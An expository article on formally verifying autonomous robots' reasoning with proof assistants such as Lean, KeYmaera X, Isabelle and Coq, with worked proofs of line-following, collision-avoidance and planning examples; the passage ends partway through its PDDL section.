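# Verifying the reasoning of autonomous robots in proof assistants

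## What a proof assistant checks and what a robot's reasoning consists of

An autonomous robot is a machine that moves through the physical world and chooses its own actions. Between a sensor reading and a motor command, its software has to work out where the robot is, what it should do next, which way to go, and how fast to turn each wheel. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the software does this correctly. People or AI systems write the proof as code in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Mathematicians use the same tools for pure mathematics. According to the official textbook of the proof assistant Lean, once an engineer has described a machine in mathematical terms, showing that it meets its specification (the formal statement of what it must do) is also a form of theorem proving.

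In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) concluded that testing and simulation alone are not enough to verify autonomous robots. They are enough for many other engineered products, but autonomous robots depend on complex decision-making software and increasingly work in places where a mistake can hurt someone.

### From a definition to a checked proof

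A robot follows a painted line on the floor. It starts at a sideways offset e from the line, and each step of its controller multiplies the offset by a fixed number a. If a lies between −1 and 1, a robot that starts within a distance r of the line should always stay within r of it. The Lean 4 code below states and proves this. It adapts an example from Mejari, Piga and Forgione's *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an introduction to Lean for control engineers.

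```lean
import Mathlib

def offset (a e : ℝ) : ℕ → ℝ
  | 0 => e
  | k + 1 => a * offset a e k

theorem stays_within (a e r : ℝ) (gain : |a| ≤ 1)
    (start : |e| ≤ r) (k : ℕ) : |offset a e k| ≤ r := by
  induction k with
  | zero => simpa [offset] using start
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [offset, abs_mul]
    nlinarith [abs_nonneg (offset a e k)]
```

The `def` block defines the offset at step 0 as e and the offset at step k + 1 as a times the offset at step k. The theorem comes next. Its brackets contain the numbers it is about and its two assumptions, named `gain` and `start`. The conclusion follows the last colon, and everything after `by` is the proof.

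In Lean every expression, including a proof, has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a proof of |e| ≤ r has the type |e| ≤ r. A theorem is therefore a type, and proving it means building a term (an expression) of that type. The term for `stays_within` is in effect a function that takes the numbers a, e, r and k, a proof that |a| ≤ 1 and a proof that |e| ≤ r, and returns a proof of the bound at step k. Lean checks the proof by confirming that the term has the right type, much as a compiler confirms that a program never adds a number to a word.

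Such terms are tedious to write by hand, so people use tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece while Lean displays what remains to prove. The tactic `induction` splits the claim into two cases. For k = 0, the claim is the assumption `start`. In the other case, Lean supplies a proof `ih` that the bound holds at step k, and the goal is to prove the bound at step k + 1. The tactic `rw` unfolds the definition, which turns the goal into |a| · |offset at step k| ≤ r. The tactic `nlinarith` then searches for a combination of known inequalities that proves this goal. It succeeds because |a| is at most 1, so the product is at most |offset at step k|, which is at most r. The bound is an example of an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Safety proofs about robots rely heavily on invariants.

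When no goals remain, Lean passes the finished term to its kernel, a small program that applies the rules of the logic and accepts or rejects the term. Nobody needs to trust `nlinarith`, a fairly complicated piece of search code, because the kernel would reject any bad term that a bug led it to produce. Doll and Shames (2026) note in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* that all automation of this kind adds convenience, while correctness depends on the kernel alone. The kernel checks a proof by an AI system in the same way as one by a professor. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes a kernel in C++, with independent re-implementations in Rust and Lean, so that one can check another.

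The kernel contains hardly any mathematics. Real numbers, absolute values and the lemma `abs_mul` all come from a library, and the kernel has also checked every lemma in that library. The proofs ultimately rest on axioms, which are statements the system accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms. An author can add more, or can close any unfinished goal with the placeholder `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` shows whether a theorem depends on added axioms or on `sorry`.

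### What the kernel leaves to people

In *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, Coretto (2026) stresses that the kernel certifies only that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses. It does not check whether the hypotheses are reasonable. Nothing in `stays_within` ties `offset` to a robot. If the wheels slip and add a small extra error to the real offset at every step, the theorem remains true but no longer describes that robot. If r is negative, no robot can satisfy `start`, so the theorem is vacuously true.

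Definitions also need scrutiny. In Lean, dividing any real number by zero gives zero. Mejari and colleagues show how this affects a simple estimator that recovers an unknown parameter by dividing a measured output by the input that caused it. When the input is zero, the estimate is zero whatever the true value, so the theorem that the estimator is exact needs the explicit assumption that the input is not zero. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that a theorem about integer multiplication is worth little if the proof assistant's definition of integer multiplication is wrong. Only a person who reads the definitions can catch such errors, and people sometimes miss them.

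Still, having to write down every assumption is useful in itself. Mejari and colleagues also formalized in Lean a lemma from Lennart Ljung's textbook on system identification, the fitting of models of machines to measurements. The lemma gives a filter that recovers random noise e(t) from the disturbance v(t) it produces. Ljung's proof reorders an infinite double sum without comment. Lean requires a justification for that step, which turned out to need an extra condition. For example, if e(t) = 2⁻ᵗ and v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t − 1), then v(t) is always zero, so the filter returns zero instead of e(t). This sequence hardly counts as noise, since it grows without limit into the past, and the lemma does hold for all bounded noise. For unbounded white noise of finite variance, it holds with probability one. The correction is small, but whether a guarantee covers every run or almost every run may well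 matter to someone designing a robot's position estimator.

### Testing, model checking and proof

A tester would run the line-following robot, or a simulation of it, from a hundred starting offsets for a thousand steps each. Even if all hundred runs succeed, the tester can only infer how the robot would behave in other runs.

In model checking, the engineer describes the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program explores the reachable states automatically. The program either reports that no reachable state breaks the requirement or gives a path to one that does. The user doesn't have to write a proof, and the failing path is often the most useful result. These advantages explain why model checkers appear so often in Luckcuck and colleagues' table of case studies, which includes SPIN for a pilotless aircraft, PRISM for a swarm of foraging robots, and UPPAAL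 for a learning robot used outdoors. The difficulty is the number of states, which multiplies with every added component. Even one robot's offset is a real number with infinitely many possible values, so to use model checking, an engineer must divide those values into finitely many cells or find a symbolic description that covers them.

The thirteen-line proof above covers every step k and all real a, e and r that satisfy the assumptions, but someone has to find the argument. A failed attempt may mean that the claim is false or only that the author has not found the right argument, and the proof assistant usually does not show which.

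### The provers

Most of the results on robots come from a handful of systems.

- **Lean 4** goes together with mathlib, a community library of mathematics that held over two million lines by 2025, according to Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).
- **Rocq**, which had the name Coq before version 9.0, rests on a type theory similar to Lean's and can extract runnable programs from its definitions, in languages such as OCaml.
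- **Isabelle/HOL** is the higher-order-logic version of Isabelle, and its users share the Archive of Formal Proofs, which a 2025 talk at EuroProofNet put at two to three times the size of mathlib.
- **HOL4** uses a closely related logic, and its developers enforce the rules through a protected data type: only the kernel's own functions can create a value of type "theorem".
- **PVS**, from the research institute SRI, combines an interactive prover with decision procedures, algorithms that settle whole classes of formulas by themselves, and with a model checker, as SRI's *PVS Introduction* sets out.
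- **KeYmaera X** is a specialised prover for hybrid systems, models that combine step-by-step program decisions with continuous physical motion, and has a core of about 2,000 lines.

A typical claim in KeYmaera X has the form [α]φ, where α is the controller together with the equations of motion. The formula means that every run of α satisfies φ, while ⟨α⟩φ means that at least one run does. In *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, Platzer uses [α]φ for safety and ⟨α⟩φ for reaching a goal.

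### The layers of a robot's software

Engineers divide a robot's reasoning among several programs arranged in layers, and each layer needs its own kind of theorem. The table uses an imaginary warehouse robot that carries crates between shelves, and all its numbers are invented.

| Layer | Its job | A claim one could prove | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and state estimation | Work out where the robot and nearby objects are | The estimated position is within 5 cm of the true one | Sensor errors stay inside stated bounds |
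| Task planning | Choose the order of actions | The plan ends with the crate in bay 4, and each action is possible when its turn comes | The actions have the effects that their descriptions give |
| Motion planning | Choose a path | The path keeps the robot's centre at least 50 cm from every shelf on the map | The map is right to within 5 cm |
| Control | Turn the path into motor commands | The estimated position stays within 10 cm of the path | Commands arrive on time, and the motors respond as the model predicts |
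| Compiled code | Run all of the above as machine instructions | The machine code does only what the source program allows | The processor follows its manual |
| Middleware and operating system | Carry messages between programs and share out processor time | Every motor command arrives intact within 20 milliseconds | The hardware clock and memory work |

The lowest layer is the physical world: the floor, wheels, batteries, and people stepping out from behind shelves. Theorems are about a physical model of this layer, not the layer itself. The model consists of the equations and bounds that describe the robot's body and surroundings.

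### Joining the layers

Proving every claim in the table does not establish that the robot avoids the shelves, because that also depends on the robot's size. The path keeps 50 cm away from the shelves on the map. Subtracting 10 cm for controller error, 5 cm for estimator error and 5 cm for map error leaves the robot's true centre at least 30 cm from any real shelf. If the robot is a disc with a radius of 25 cm, it clears the shelves by at least 5 cm. If the radius is 35 cm, the robot could hit a shelf even though all six layer theorems still hold.

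So a theorem about the whole stack needs two kinds of proof. The first shows, for each layer, that if its assumptions A hold, its guarantee G holds. The second shows that each of these assumptions follows from other layers' guarantees or from an explicit assumption E about the physical world. Combining these proofs gives a single theorem that if E holds, the robot is safe.

A good deal can go wrong in the second sort of proof. A guarantee may have the wrong form. If a controller assumes that estimates are always within 5 cm of the truth, an estimator that achieves this 99% of the time is not enough. At fifty estimates a second, it would miss about once every two seconds. Assumptions can also be circular. The estimator may assume that the wheels hardly slip, which depends on the controller braking gently, which in turn depends on the estimator being right about where the robot is. Induction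 over time can break the circle, as in the line-following example, with the guarantees up to one step supplying the assumptions for the next. That induction needs its own proof, because two separate theorems do not establish it just by having matching phrases.

If one team proves its planner correct in Isabelle/HOL and another proves its controller correct in KeYmaera X, combining the results also requires a translation between two logics, which must itself be proved correct or trusted. Doll and Shames give this as a reason to build control theory on Lean's mathlib, where every branch of the subject shares one set of definitions. Other layers are starting to become available in Lean too. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents, working in parallel, ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

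For compiled code, the link between layers is usually refinement. A detailed program refines a more abstract model if the model allows every behaviour of the program. If all behaviours of the model are safe, then the program is safe too, and nobody has to repeat the safety argument at the level of machine instructions. In Platzer's notation, [α]φ carries over to anything that refines α, but ⟨α⟩φ does not, so progress needs a separate proof. For example, if a model allows the robot to drive or to wait, a program that always waits is a correct refinement and keeps the robot safe, but the robot will never deliver a crate.

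*Keel* (2026) applies refinement to ordinary system software. Keel is a program that runs inside the Linux operating system and checks proofs about small pieces of code before Linux runs them. Its developers first wrote the checker as a function in Lean and proved it logically sound. They then proved that a second version, in a C-like language, refines the first. The last steps have no proof. A printer turns the C-like version into real C, and an ordinary compiler compiles it.

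That printer and compiler are part of Keel's trusted base, which is everything that has to be correct for a theorem to mean what it appears to mean but has not been proved. The developers list the rest of it, including the formal semantics of the C-like language and the specification of the Linux functions that Keel calls. Even a plain theorem in Lean has a trusted base. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a strict procedure for checking proofs from untrustworthy sources, but a user who follows it still relies on the soundness of the logic, the kernel's implementation, the checking tool and its sandbox, and a human reading of the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds the operating system and hardware of the computer that did the checking.

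Researchers can shrink a trusted base by proving parts of it. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* presents a proof assistant verified down to its machine code. For robots, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, in *VeriPhy*, built a pipeline that turns a proved KeYmaera X model into an executable controller and proves that each step preserves the safety result. One difficulty was that the model uses exact real numbers, while a processor's arithmetic is limited. The pipeline uses KeYmaera X, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL. To avoid trusting KeYmaera X's own core, they also built a verified checker for the proofs it exports, as WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* explains. They tried the resulting controllers on commodity robot hardware. Safety still depended on whether the physical model matched the robot's surroundings, which no prover can establish, so *VeriPhy* generates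 runtime monitors that compare the model with sensor readings while the robot is driving.

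## Proving that a moving robot does not collide

Bohrer and colleagues applied their pipeline to a model of a small robot that drives down a corridor towards an obstacle. Its distance from the obstacle is d, its top speed is V, and its controller chooses a new speed at least once every ε seconds. The controller may let the robot drive only if d ≥ εV; otherwise, the robot has to stop. Since εV is the furthest the robot can travel before the next decision, it cannot run into the obstacle in the meantime.

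### The robot as a hybrid program

KeYmaera X works in differential dynamic logic, which includes a small language for describing machines and their motion. Programs in this language, known as hybrid programs, combine commands with differential equations. The corridor robot takes four lines:

```
ctrl  ≡ (drive ∪ stop); t := 0
drive ≡ ?(d ≥ εV); v := *; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)
stop  ≡ v := 0
plant ≡ {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε}
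```

In the first line, ∪ stands for a choice that the model leaves open. The controller either drives or stops, and then resets a timer t. The command v := * gives v any value, and a test such as ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V) ends the run unless its condition holds. Together they let the robot pick any speed between 0 and V, provided that the distance test has succeeded. The last line models the physics, with the distance shrinking at the rate v while the timer advances, for any length of time up to ε.

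The safety claim is a single formula:

```
d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0  →  [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0
```

The star repeats control and motion any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the property holds for every possible run. So if the robot starts on the safe side of the obstacle, it stays there however long it drives and whichever speeds it picks. The model treats touching the obstacle (d = 0) as safe.

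Mathematically, a hybrid program is a set of pairs of states, each made up of a state before a run and a state that the run can reach. A run that fails a test reaches no state, so [α]φ places no requirement on it. This is harmless for the choice of speed, but the condition t ≤ ε also excludes every run in which the controller acts late, so the theorem assumes that the controller acts on time. If that condition were impossible to satisfy, the theorem would be vacuously true.

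### One cycle, and then all of them

KeYmaera X proves a formula about a program by replacing it with formulas about the program's parts. For instance, a choice is safe exactly when both options are safe, so [α ∪ β]φ becomes [α]φ ∧ [β]φ. Proving a loop safe requires an invariant J and proofs that J holds at the start, that one pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the safety condition. For the corridor robot, J can be the safety condition itself, d ≥ 0. The first and last proofs are then trivial, and only the proof about the single pass takes work.

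Suppose that d ≥ 0 when the controller wakes up. If it stops the robot, d does not change. If it lets the robot drive at some speed v, the distance test has guaranteed that d ≥ εV, and V is at least v, so d ≥ εv. While the robot moves, a second invariant holds:

```
d ≥ v(ε − t)
```

The right-hand side is the distance the robot can still cover before the next decision. The inequality is true at t = 0, as just shown. After that, both sides shrink at the same rate v, so it remains true. Because t never exceeds ε, the right-hand side is never negative, so d ≥ 0 throughout the cycle.

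KeYmaera X can check the second invariant by comparing rates of change, without solving the differential equation. This helps a great deal when the robot moves along a curve, but hardly matters when it moves in a straight line at constant speed. Once KeYmaera X has eliminated the program and the equations, only inequalities between real numbers remain. An algorithm called quantifier elimination can decide all of these, although its running time may grow enormously with the number of variables. Bohrer and colleagues found that, for models of this size, the proof is typically automatic once a person has supplied the invariants.

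For example, suppose V = 0.5 m/s and ε = 0.2 s, so the robot needs εV = 0.1 m of clearance to be allowed to drive. It starts 0.25 m from the obstacle and always drives at top speed. The first cycle takes it to 0.15 m, which is enough for another, and the second takes it to 0.05 m. The test then fails and the robot stops. Without the test, a third cycle would have put it 0.05 m inside the obstacle.

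The rule is stricter than necessary. From 0.05 m away, the robot could safely move forward at 0.2 m/s, since it would cover only 0.04 m in one cycle. To permit this, the controller could choose v first and then test d ≥ εv. The proof above would still work, because the second invariant requires only that d ≥ εv at the start of the cycle.

The real robot had a top speed of 25 cm/s and a control cycle of between 180 and 220 milliseconds, so it could travel up to 5.5 cm (εV) in one cycle. In the model the robot stops instantly, but the real one rolled on for about 2.5 cm from full speed. Bohrer and colleagues allowed for this in the distance reading they gave the controller. That was reasonable for a slow robot with good brakes, but a heavier or faster one needs a model that includes braking.

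### The same proof as an induction in Lean

Lean has no built-in definition of a hybrid program, so one way to state the theorem is to number the control cycles. Here d k is the distance at the start of cycle k, v k is the speed during the cycle, and t k is its duration.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem no_collision (V ε : ℝ) (d v t : ℕ → ℝ)
    (start : 0 ≤ d 0)
    (speed : ∀ k, 0 ≤ v k ∧ v k ≤ V)
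    (time : ∀ k, 0 ≤ t k ∧ t k ≤ ε)
    (checked : ∀ k, v k = 0 ∨ ε * V ≤ d k)
    (motion : ∀ k, d (k + 1) = d k - v k * t k) (k : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ d k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact start
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [motion k]
    rcases checked k with still | room
    · rw [still]; linarith
    · have far : v k * t k ≤ V * ε :=
        mul_le_mul (speed k).2 (time k).2 (time k).1
          (le_trans (speed k).1 (speed k).2)
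      linarith
```

The induction serves the same purpose as the loop invariant, and the proof for a single cycle has two cases, one where the robot stands still and one where it has room to drive. Every assumption of the hybrid program appears as a named hypothesis, including the assumption that the controller runs on time, which is now `time`. Since a cycle may be shorter than ε, any moment between decisions can be treated as the end of a shorter cycle, so the theorem covers those moments too. A proof in Rocq would have the same structure.

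The difference is in `motion`, which contains a solution to the differential equation that somebody worked out by hand. This equation is easy to solve, but the one for a robot that accelerates along a curve is harder. Someone writing a proof in Lean or Rocq then has to use the library's theorems about derivatives and integrals, or find explicit formulas for the path and prove facts about those.

### Braking, curves and moving obstacles

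In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) used KeYmaera X to verify robots that need time to brake, drive along arcs in the plane and share the floor with moving obstacles. They started from the 1997 dynamic window algorithm, in which a robot considers many possible arcs, discards those on which it could not stop before the nearest obstacle, and takes the best of the rest by some measure of progress. Safety depends only on which arcs the robot discards, so the proofs ignore how it ranks the rest.

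The robot in these models is a point, so the engineer has to enlarge every obstacle by the robot's size. It only drives forwards. It can brake with a deceleration of b, accelerate at up to A, and revise its decision at least every ε seconds. Mitsch and colleagues describe its heading by a unit vector instead of the usual angle, because an angle would require sines and cosines, and arithmetic with those functions is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every formula. The vector's two components obey simple differential equations, and quantifier elimination can handle the resulting inequalities.

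Moving obstacles also make safety harder to define, because no robot can prevent every collision if someone is determined to ram it. The main theorems therefore use three definitions of safety, each with its own assumptions about the obstacles.

| Definition | What the theorem guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never touches an obstacle | They never move |
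| Passive safety | The robot never touches an obstacle while it is moving | They never go faster than V |
| Passive friendly safety | While moving, the robot also keeps enough distance for an obstacle to stop in time | They never go faster than V, can brake with at least b₀, and react within τ seconds |

Passive safety allows a robot to stop just around a blind corner, where a forklift truck has no chance of avoiding it, because the robot is standing still when the truck hits it. Passive friendly safety rules this out. Its proof has an additional part of the form ⟨obstacle⟩φ, which states that once the robot has stopped, the obstacle has at least one way to come to rest without a collision, namely braking. The robot must therefore leave the truck enough room to brake, though the collision still happens if the driver doesn't.

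A fourth definition covers robots that cannot see all around them. Such a robot is responsible only for collisions with obstacles in its field of view, and it must always be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its curve.

### How much distance the robot needs

For passive safety, the robot may accelerate along a new curve only if the following condition holds. Here s is the robot's speed, p is its position and o is the obstacle's position. V is now the obstacle's top speed, not the robot's.

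```
‖p − o‖∞  >  s²/2b + V·s/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(s + V))
```

The formula is easier to read if we regroup its terms by what happens in the worst case. The robot has just chosen to accelerate and cannot revise that choice for ε seconds. It then brakes as hard as it can from a speed of s + Aε. The obstacle moves straight towards the robot the whole time. The table gives each part for an illustrative robot with s = 1 m/s, A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.05 s, and an obstacle with V = 1 m/s.

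| Part of the distance | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's travel before its next decision | εs + Aε²/2 | 0.05 m |
| Its braking distance from the higher speed | (s + Aε)²/2b | 0.55 m |
| The obstacle's approach in the meantime | V·(ε + (s + Aε)/b) | 1.10 m |
| Total | | 1.70 m |

If obstacles never move, V is zero, so the last part vanishes and 0.60 m is enough. The original dynamic window algorithm required only s²/2b, which is 0.50 m here and neglects the reaction time. The proofs revealed that this distance was too short, since a robot that accelerated there could end up about 10 cm too far forward.

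A proof attempt can also show that an algorithm needs to be replaced. KeYmaera's *Case Study* describes a surgical robot for operations on the base of the skull, with a control algorithm that pushes back against the surgeon's hand in certain directions. The researchers found that the algorithm was unsafe in general and identified exactly what could go wrong. They then used the logic to design a replacement, which they proved safe for all inputs.

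The loop invariant for passive safety is shorter than the condition for accelerating. It requires only that, whenever the robot is moving,

```
‖p − o‖ > s²/2b + V·s/b
```

The right-hand side is the most that the gap between the robot and the obstacle can shrink if the robot brakes to a stop now. If it brakes for u seconds, its speed falls to s − bu, and the gap shrinks by at most su − bu²/2 + Vu. Subtracting this from the right-hand side leaves (s − bu)²/2b + V(s − bu)/b, which is the same expression with the new speed. Braking therefore preserves the invariant, so the robot can always brake safely. The longer condition ensures that the invariant will still hold after ε seconds of acceleration.

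The argument so far covers only a robot driving in a straight line. On an arc, the robot's distance from its starting point is never more than the length of the arc, so the same distance is enough. The formal proof puts a square around the robot's starting position and shows that the robot stays inside it. The condition therefore uses the norm ‖·‖∞, which is the larger of the sideways and lengthways distances. This keeps the arithmetic manageable but makes the condition somewhat stricter, because an obstacle 1.41 m away diagonally counts as 1 m away.

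When a robot turns sharply, the condition requires even more unnecessary distance. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot with a speed of 4 and a reaction time of 1 that drives in a circle with a circumference of 2. It goes round twice between decisions and never gets further than about 0.64 from where it started, but the condition requires a distance of more than 4. They proved a second condition for such cases, which compares the obstacle's distance from the circle with how far the obstacle could travel before the robot stops.

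Whether these distances are practical depends on the building. In a corridor with 1.25 m to the nearest obstacle, a robot with the braking, acceleration and reaction time in the table may drive at up to 1.48 m/s if nothing else moves, but only 0.77 m/s if obstacles move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, the limits are 0.61 m/s and 0.12 m/s. At 0.12 m/s, the robot would probably frustrate people behind it.

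### Errors in sensors and brakes

The condition assumes that the robot knows its exact position and speed and that its brakes slow it as much as the controller commands. Mitsch and colleagues dropped each of these assumptions in turn and proved that the robot is still passively safe if it keeps a larger distance. The last column continues the example above, in which the distance without errors was 1.70 m, using invented error sizes.

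| Source of error | Change to the condition | Example | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured position is off by up to Δp | Add Δp | Δp = 5 cm | 1.75 m |
| The measured speed is off by up to Δs | Replace s with the measured speed plus Δs | Δs = 0.1 m/s, measured speed 1 m/s | 1.92 m |
| The brakes deliver as little as a fraction Δa of their power | Replace b with b·Δa | Δa = 0.8 | 2.10 m |

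Weak brakes are the biggest problem here because the robot rolls further and the obstacle has more time to approach. The theorem covers the worst case, in which the robot accelerates at full power on good ground and then has to brake on a slippery patch.

The guarantee requires a hard limit on all of these errors, but the errors of many sensors have no such limit. An engineer can choose a limit that covers, say, 95% of measurements, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability.

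The theorems also cover obstacles that change direction any number of times between the robot's decisions. In the basic model, the controller checks the condition against one arbitrarily chosen obstacle. The proof holds for every possible choice, including the nearest obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version that tracks any number of obstacles individually, each with its own top speed. That proof required an extension of the logic that KeYmaera X did not support, so they used its predecessor, KeYmaera.

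Once the invariants were known, the proof scripts were short. The script for passive safety is 12 lines long, and the one for passive friendly safety is 45. From the 12-line script, KeYmaera X built a proof of 51,956 steps in about four and a half minutes, most of which it spent on quantifier elimination. The line counts do not reflect the main effort, which was finding the right models and invariants.

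### Why the choice of path can stay unverified

The models allow any turning rate within the robot's limits and any curve that satisfies the condition, however the robot picks them. The square brackets in the theorem cover all of these choices. Any controller that follows the model's rules is a refinement of the model, so the theorem also applies to it, whether it uses the dynamic window algorithm, a random search for paths or a neural network.

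This keeps a lot of software out of the proof. Path planners are large, and engineers change them often. They can replace the planner without redoing the proof, as long as a small piece of trusted code checks each command and brakes when a command breaks the rules. For the corridor robot, Bohrer and colleagues generated that code from the model. Later sections describe how it was translated to machine instructions and run on a physical robot.

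But the controller has to obey the whole model, not just the distance condition. In the basic version, a moving robot can only accelerate fully or brake fully, so the theorem does not cover a planner that coasts or slows down gently. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved another version, in which the robot may choose any acceleration between −b and A and the condition uses the chosen value. A robot that drives backwards would need a new model.

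The condition also does not ensure that the robot gets anywhere. Mitsch and colleagues proved separately that a safe robot can reach a waypoint on a straight lane without overshooting it. The waypoint is a stretch of floor that must be longer than v·ε + v²/2b, where v is the robot's speed limit on the approach. At 0.5 m/s, with ε = 0.2 s and b = 1 m/s², that is 22.5 cm. They also proved that a robot can cross an intersection, assuming that the crossing vehicle never drops below some minimum speed. Without such an assumption the claim would be false, because the other vehicle could stop in the middle of the intersection.

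These results are about models of the algorithm and the robot's motion. Another group had earlier used Isabelle to verify a C program against the dynamic window algorithm's specification. Mitsch and colleagues describe their work as complementary because it adds continuous physical motion.

### Verified paths

A robot with an unverified planner and a trustworthy brake is safe, but it may spend much of its time braking. Some researchers have also verified the computation of the path. Theorems about paths are mostly geometric and typically guarantee that no point on the path lies inside an obstacle on the map. They do not cover how closely the robot will follow the path.

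*A Formally Verified Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi et al., 2018) presents a planner for road vehicles, developed in Isabelle/HOL, that builds a journey from a fixed set of manoeuvres. The proof shows that the resulting plan satisfies its formal specification and that rounding errors cannot make an unsafe plan look safe. These guarantees still depend on the accuracy of the models of the car, including how it carries out each manoeuvre, and of its surroundings.

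Bertot's *Safe Smooth Paths Between Straight Line Obstacles* (2024) uses Rocq for a point that moves between straight obstacles in the plane. The program divides the free space into cells, finds a route of straight segments from cell to cell, and replaces the sharp corners with Bézier curves. The simplest curve of this kind starts at a point P, ends at a point R and bends towards a third point Q:

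```
(1 − u)²·P + 2u(1 − u)·Q + u²·R,   for u from 0 to 1
```

The three coefficients are never negative and always add up to 1, so every point of the curve is a weighted average of P, Q and R and lies inside the triangle PQR. If no obstacle overlaps the triangle, none touches the curve. This reduces a question about infinitely many points to a few comparisons between straight lines, which a proof assistant handles well.

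A real robot has width and strays from its path. The warehouse robot of the previous section has a radius of 25 cm and a controller error of 10 cm, so the engineers would have to thicken every obstacle by at least 35 cm before planning a path for a point. A thickened wall is no longer a straight line, but they could enclose it in a rectangle and give the planner the four sides.

### Turning aircraft

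Aircraft cannot stop and wait, so the approach of Mitsch and colleagues does not work for them. One solution is for two aircraft on conflicting courses to turn and change altitude at the same time. They then need to be at different heights only during the period when they might be in the same place on the map. In *Envelopes and Waves*, Kouskoulas, Machado and colleagues (2022) used Coq to verify a method for computing that period.

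Each aircraft flies along a circular arc until it reaches a certain bearing and then continues in a straight line. The theorems assume only that the radius of the turn, the final bearing and the speed each lie within a known range. The radius and final bearing stay fixed throughout a manoeuvre, while the speed may vary continuously.

For any point on the map, the earliest possible arrival time is the length of the shortest permitted path divided by the highest speed. The latest is the length of the longest permitted path divided by the lowest speed. Finding these two paths is the hard part. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that, among left turns that lead to the same point, a larger radius means a longer path, and the same holds for right turns by symmetry. The shortest and longest paths therefore occur at the ends of the permitted ranges or where the aircraft reaches the point while still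 turning. Two theorems give the exact minimum and maximum lengths, each as a formula with three cases.

The main timing theorem concerns a single point that both aircraft can reach. They can collide there only between the later of their two earliest arrival times and the earlier of their two latest ones. As an invented example, suppose the first aircraft has 6 to 7 km to fly to the point at 100 to 125 m/s, so it arrives after 48 to 70 seconds. The second has 9 to 10 km to fly at 125 to 150 m/s, so it arrives after 60 to 80 seconds. They can collide at that point only between 60 and 70 seconds from now. If the second aircraft could not arrive before 75 seconds, the point would be safe. Another theorem proves that the test is exact, meaning that whenever the two intervals overlap, some permitted pair of flights leads to a collision there.

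A collision check for two aircraft must cover the whole area where they might meet. That area contains infinitely many points, and checking only a sample could miss a collision at a point in between. Kouskoulas and colleagues instead treat the possible positions of each aircraft as a wave that spreads across the map, with a front edge and a back edge, and compute when the two waves can overlap. The computation either establishes that the encounter is free of collisions or gives a time range and an area in which one could happen, which may be larger than necessary but not too small.

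The Coq library behind these results has about 40,000 lines of proof, much of it for facts that look obvious in a drawing. For example, two lines from a point outside a circle touch the circle, but an aircraft can leave its turn along only one of them, because the other would require it to reverse direction on the spot. Proving this in Coq required several versions of the arctangent function, each with its jump in a different place, and a careful definition of "between" for angles, which wrap around after a full turn. KeYmaera X avoids much of this work by never solving the equations of motion. But Kouskoulas and colleagues get exact arrival times for each point, while Mitsch and colleagues assume a moving obstacle could suddenly move in any direction at top speed.

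The tighter answer depends on stronger assumptions about how the aircraft fly. A real aircraft takes a moment to roll into a turn, so its path is not quite an arc followed by a straight line, and wind may push it sideways. Kouskoulas and colleagues expect that somewhat wider ranges for radius, bearing and speed can account for small deviations like these. Finding how wide the ranges must be for a given aircraft requires flight data.

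## Task plans: verified planners, plan checkers and plans proved for every problem

A verified path gets a robot to a shelf without a collision, but a task planner has to decide which shelf to visit and what to do there. The planner takes a description of the situation, the available actions and the goal, and searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The standard notation for such descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

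### A planning problem in PDDL

Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, use the Spanner domain as their example, a small benchmark from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picks up spanners on the way and tightens loose nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. The man could just as well be a robot with a gripper. He has three actions:

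```
(:action walk
  :parameters (?start ?end - location ?m - man)
  :precondition (and (at ?m ?start) (link ?start ?end))
  :effect (and (not (at ?m ?start)) (at ?m ?end)))

(:action pickup_spanner
  :parameters (?l - location ?s - spanner ?m - man)
  :precondition (and (at ?m ?l) (at ?s ?l))
  :effect (and (not (at ?s ?l)) (carrying ?m ?s)))

(:action tighten_nut
  :parameters (?l - location ?s - spanner ?m - man ?n - nut)
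  :precondition (and (at ?m ?l) (at ?n ?l) (carrying ?m ?s)
                     (useable ?s) (loose ?n))
  :effect (and (not (loose ?n)) (not (useable ?s)) (tightened ?n)))
```

Words that start with a question mark are parameters. Replacing them with objects turns `walk` into a particular action, such as Bob walking from the shed to location1. Doing the same with a predicate such as `at` gives an atom, for example `(at bob shed)`. A state is the set of atoms that are currently true, and all other atoms count as false.

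An action is applicable in a state s if all its preconditions hold there. It removes some atoms from s, adds others and leaves the rest alone:

```
s′ = (s \ removed) ∪ added
```

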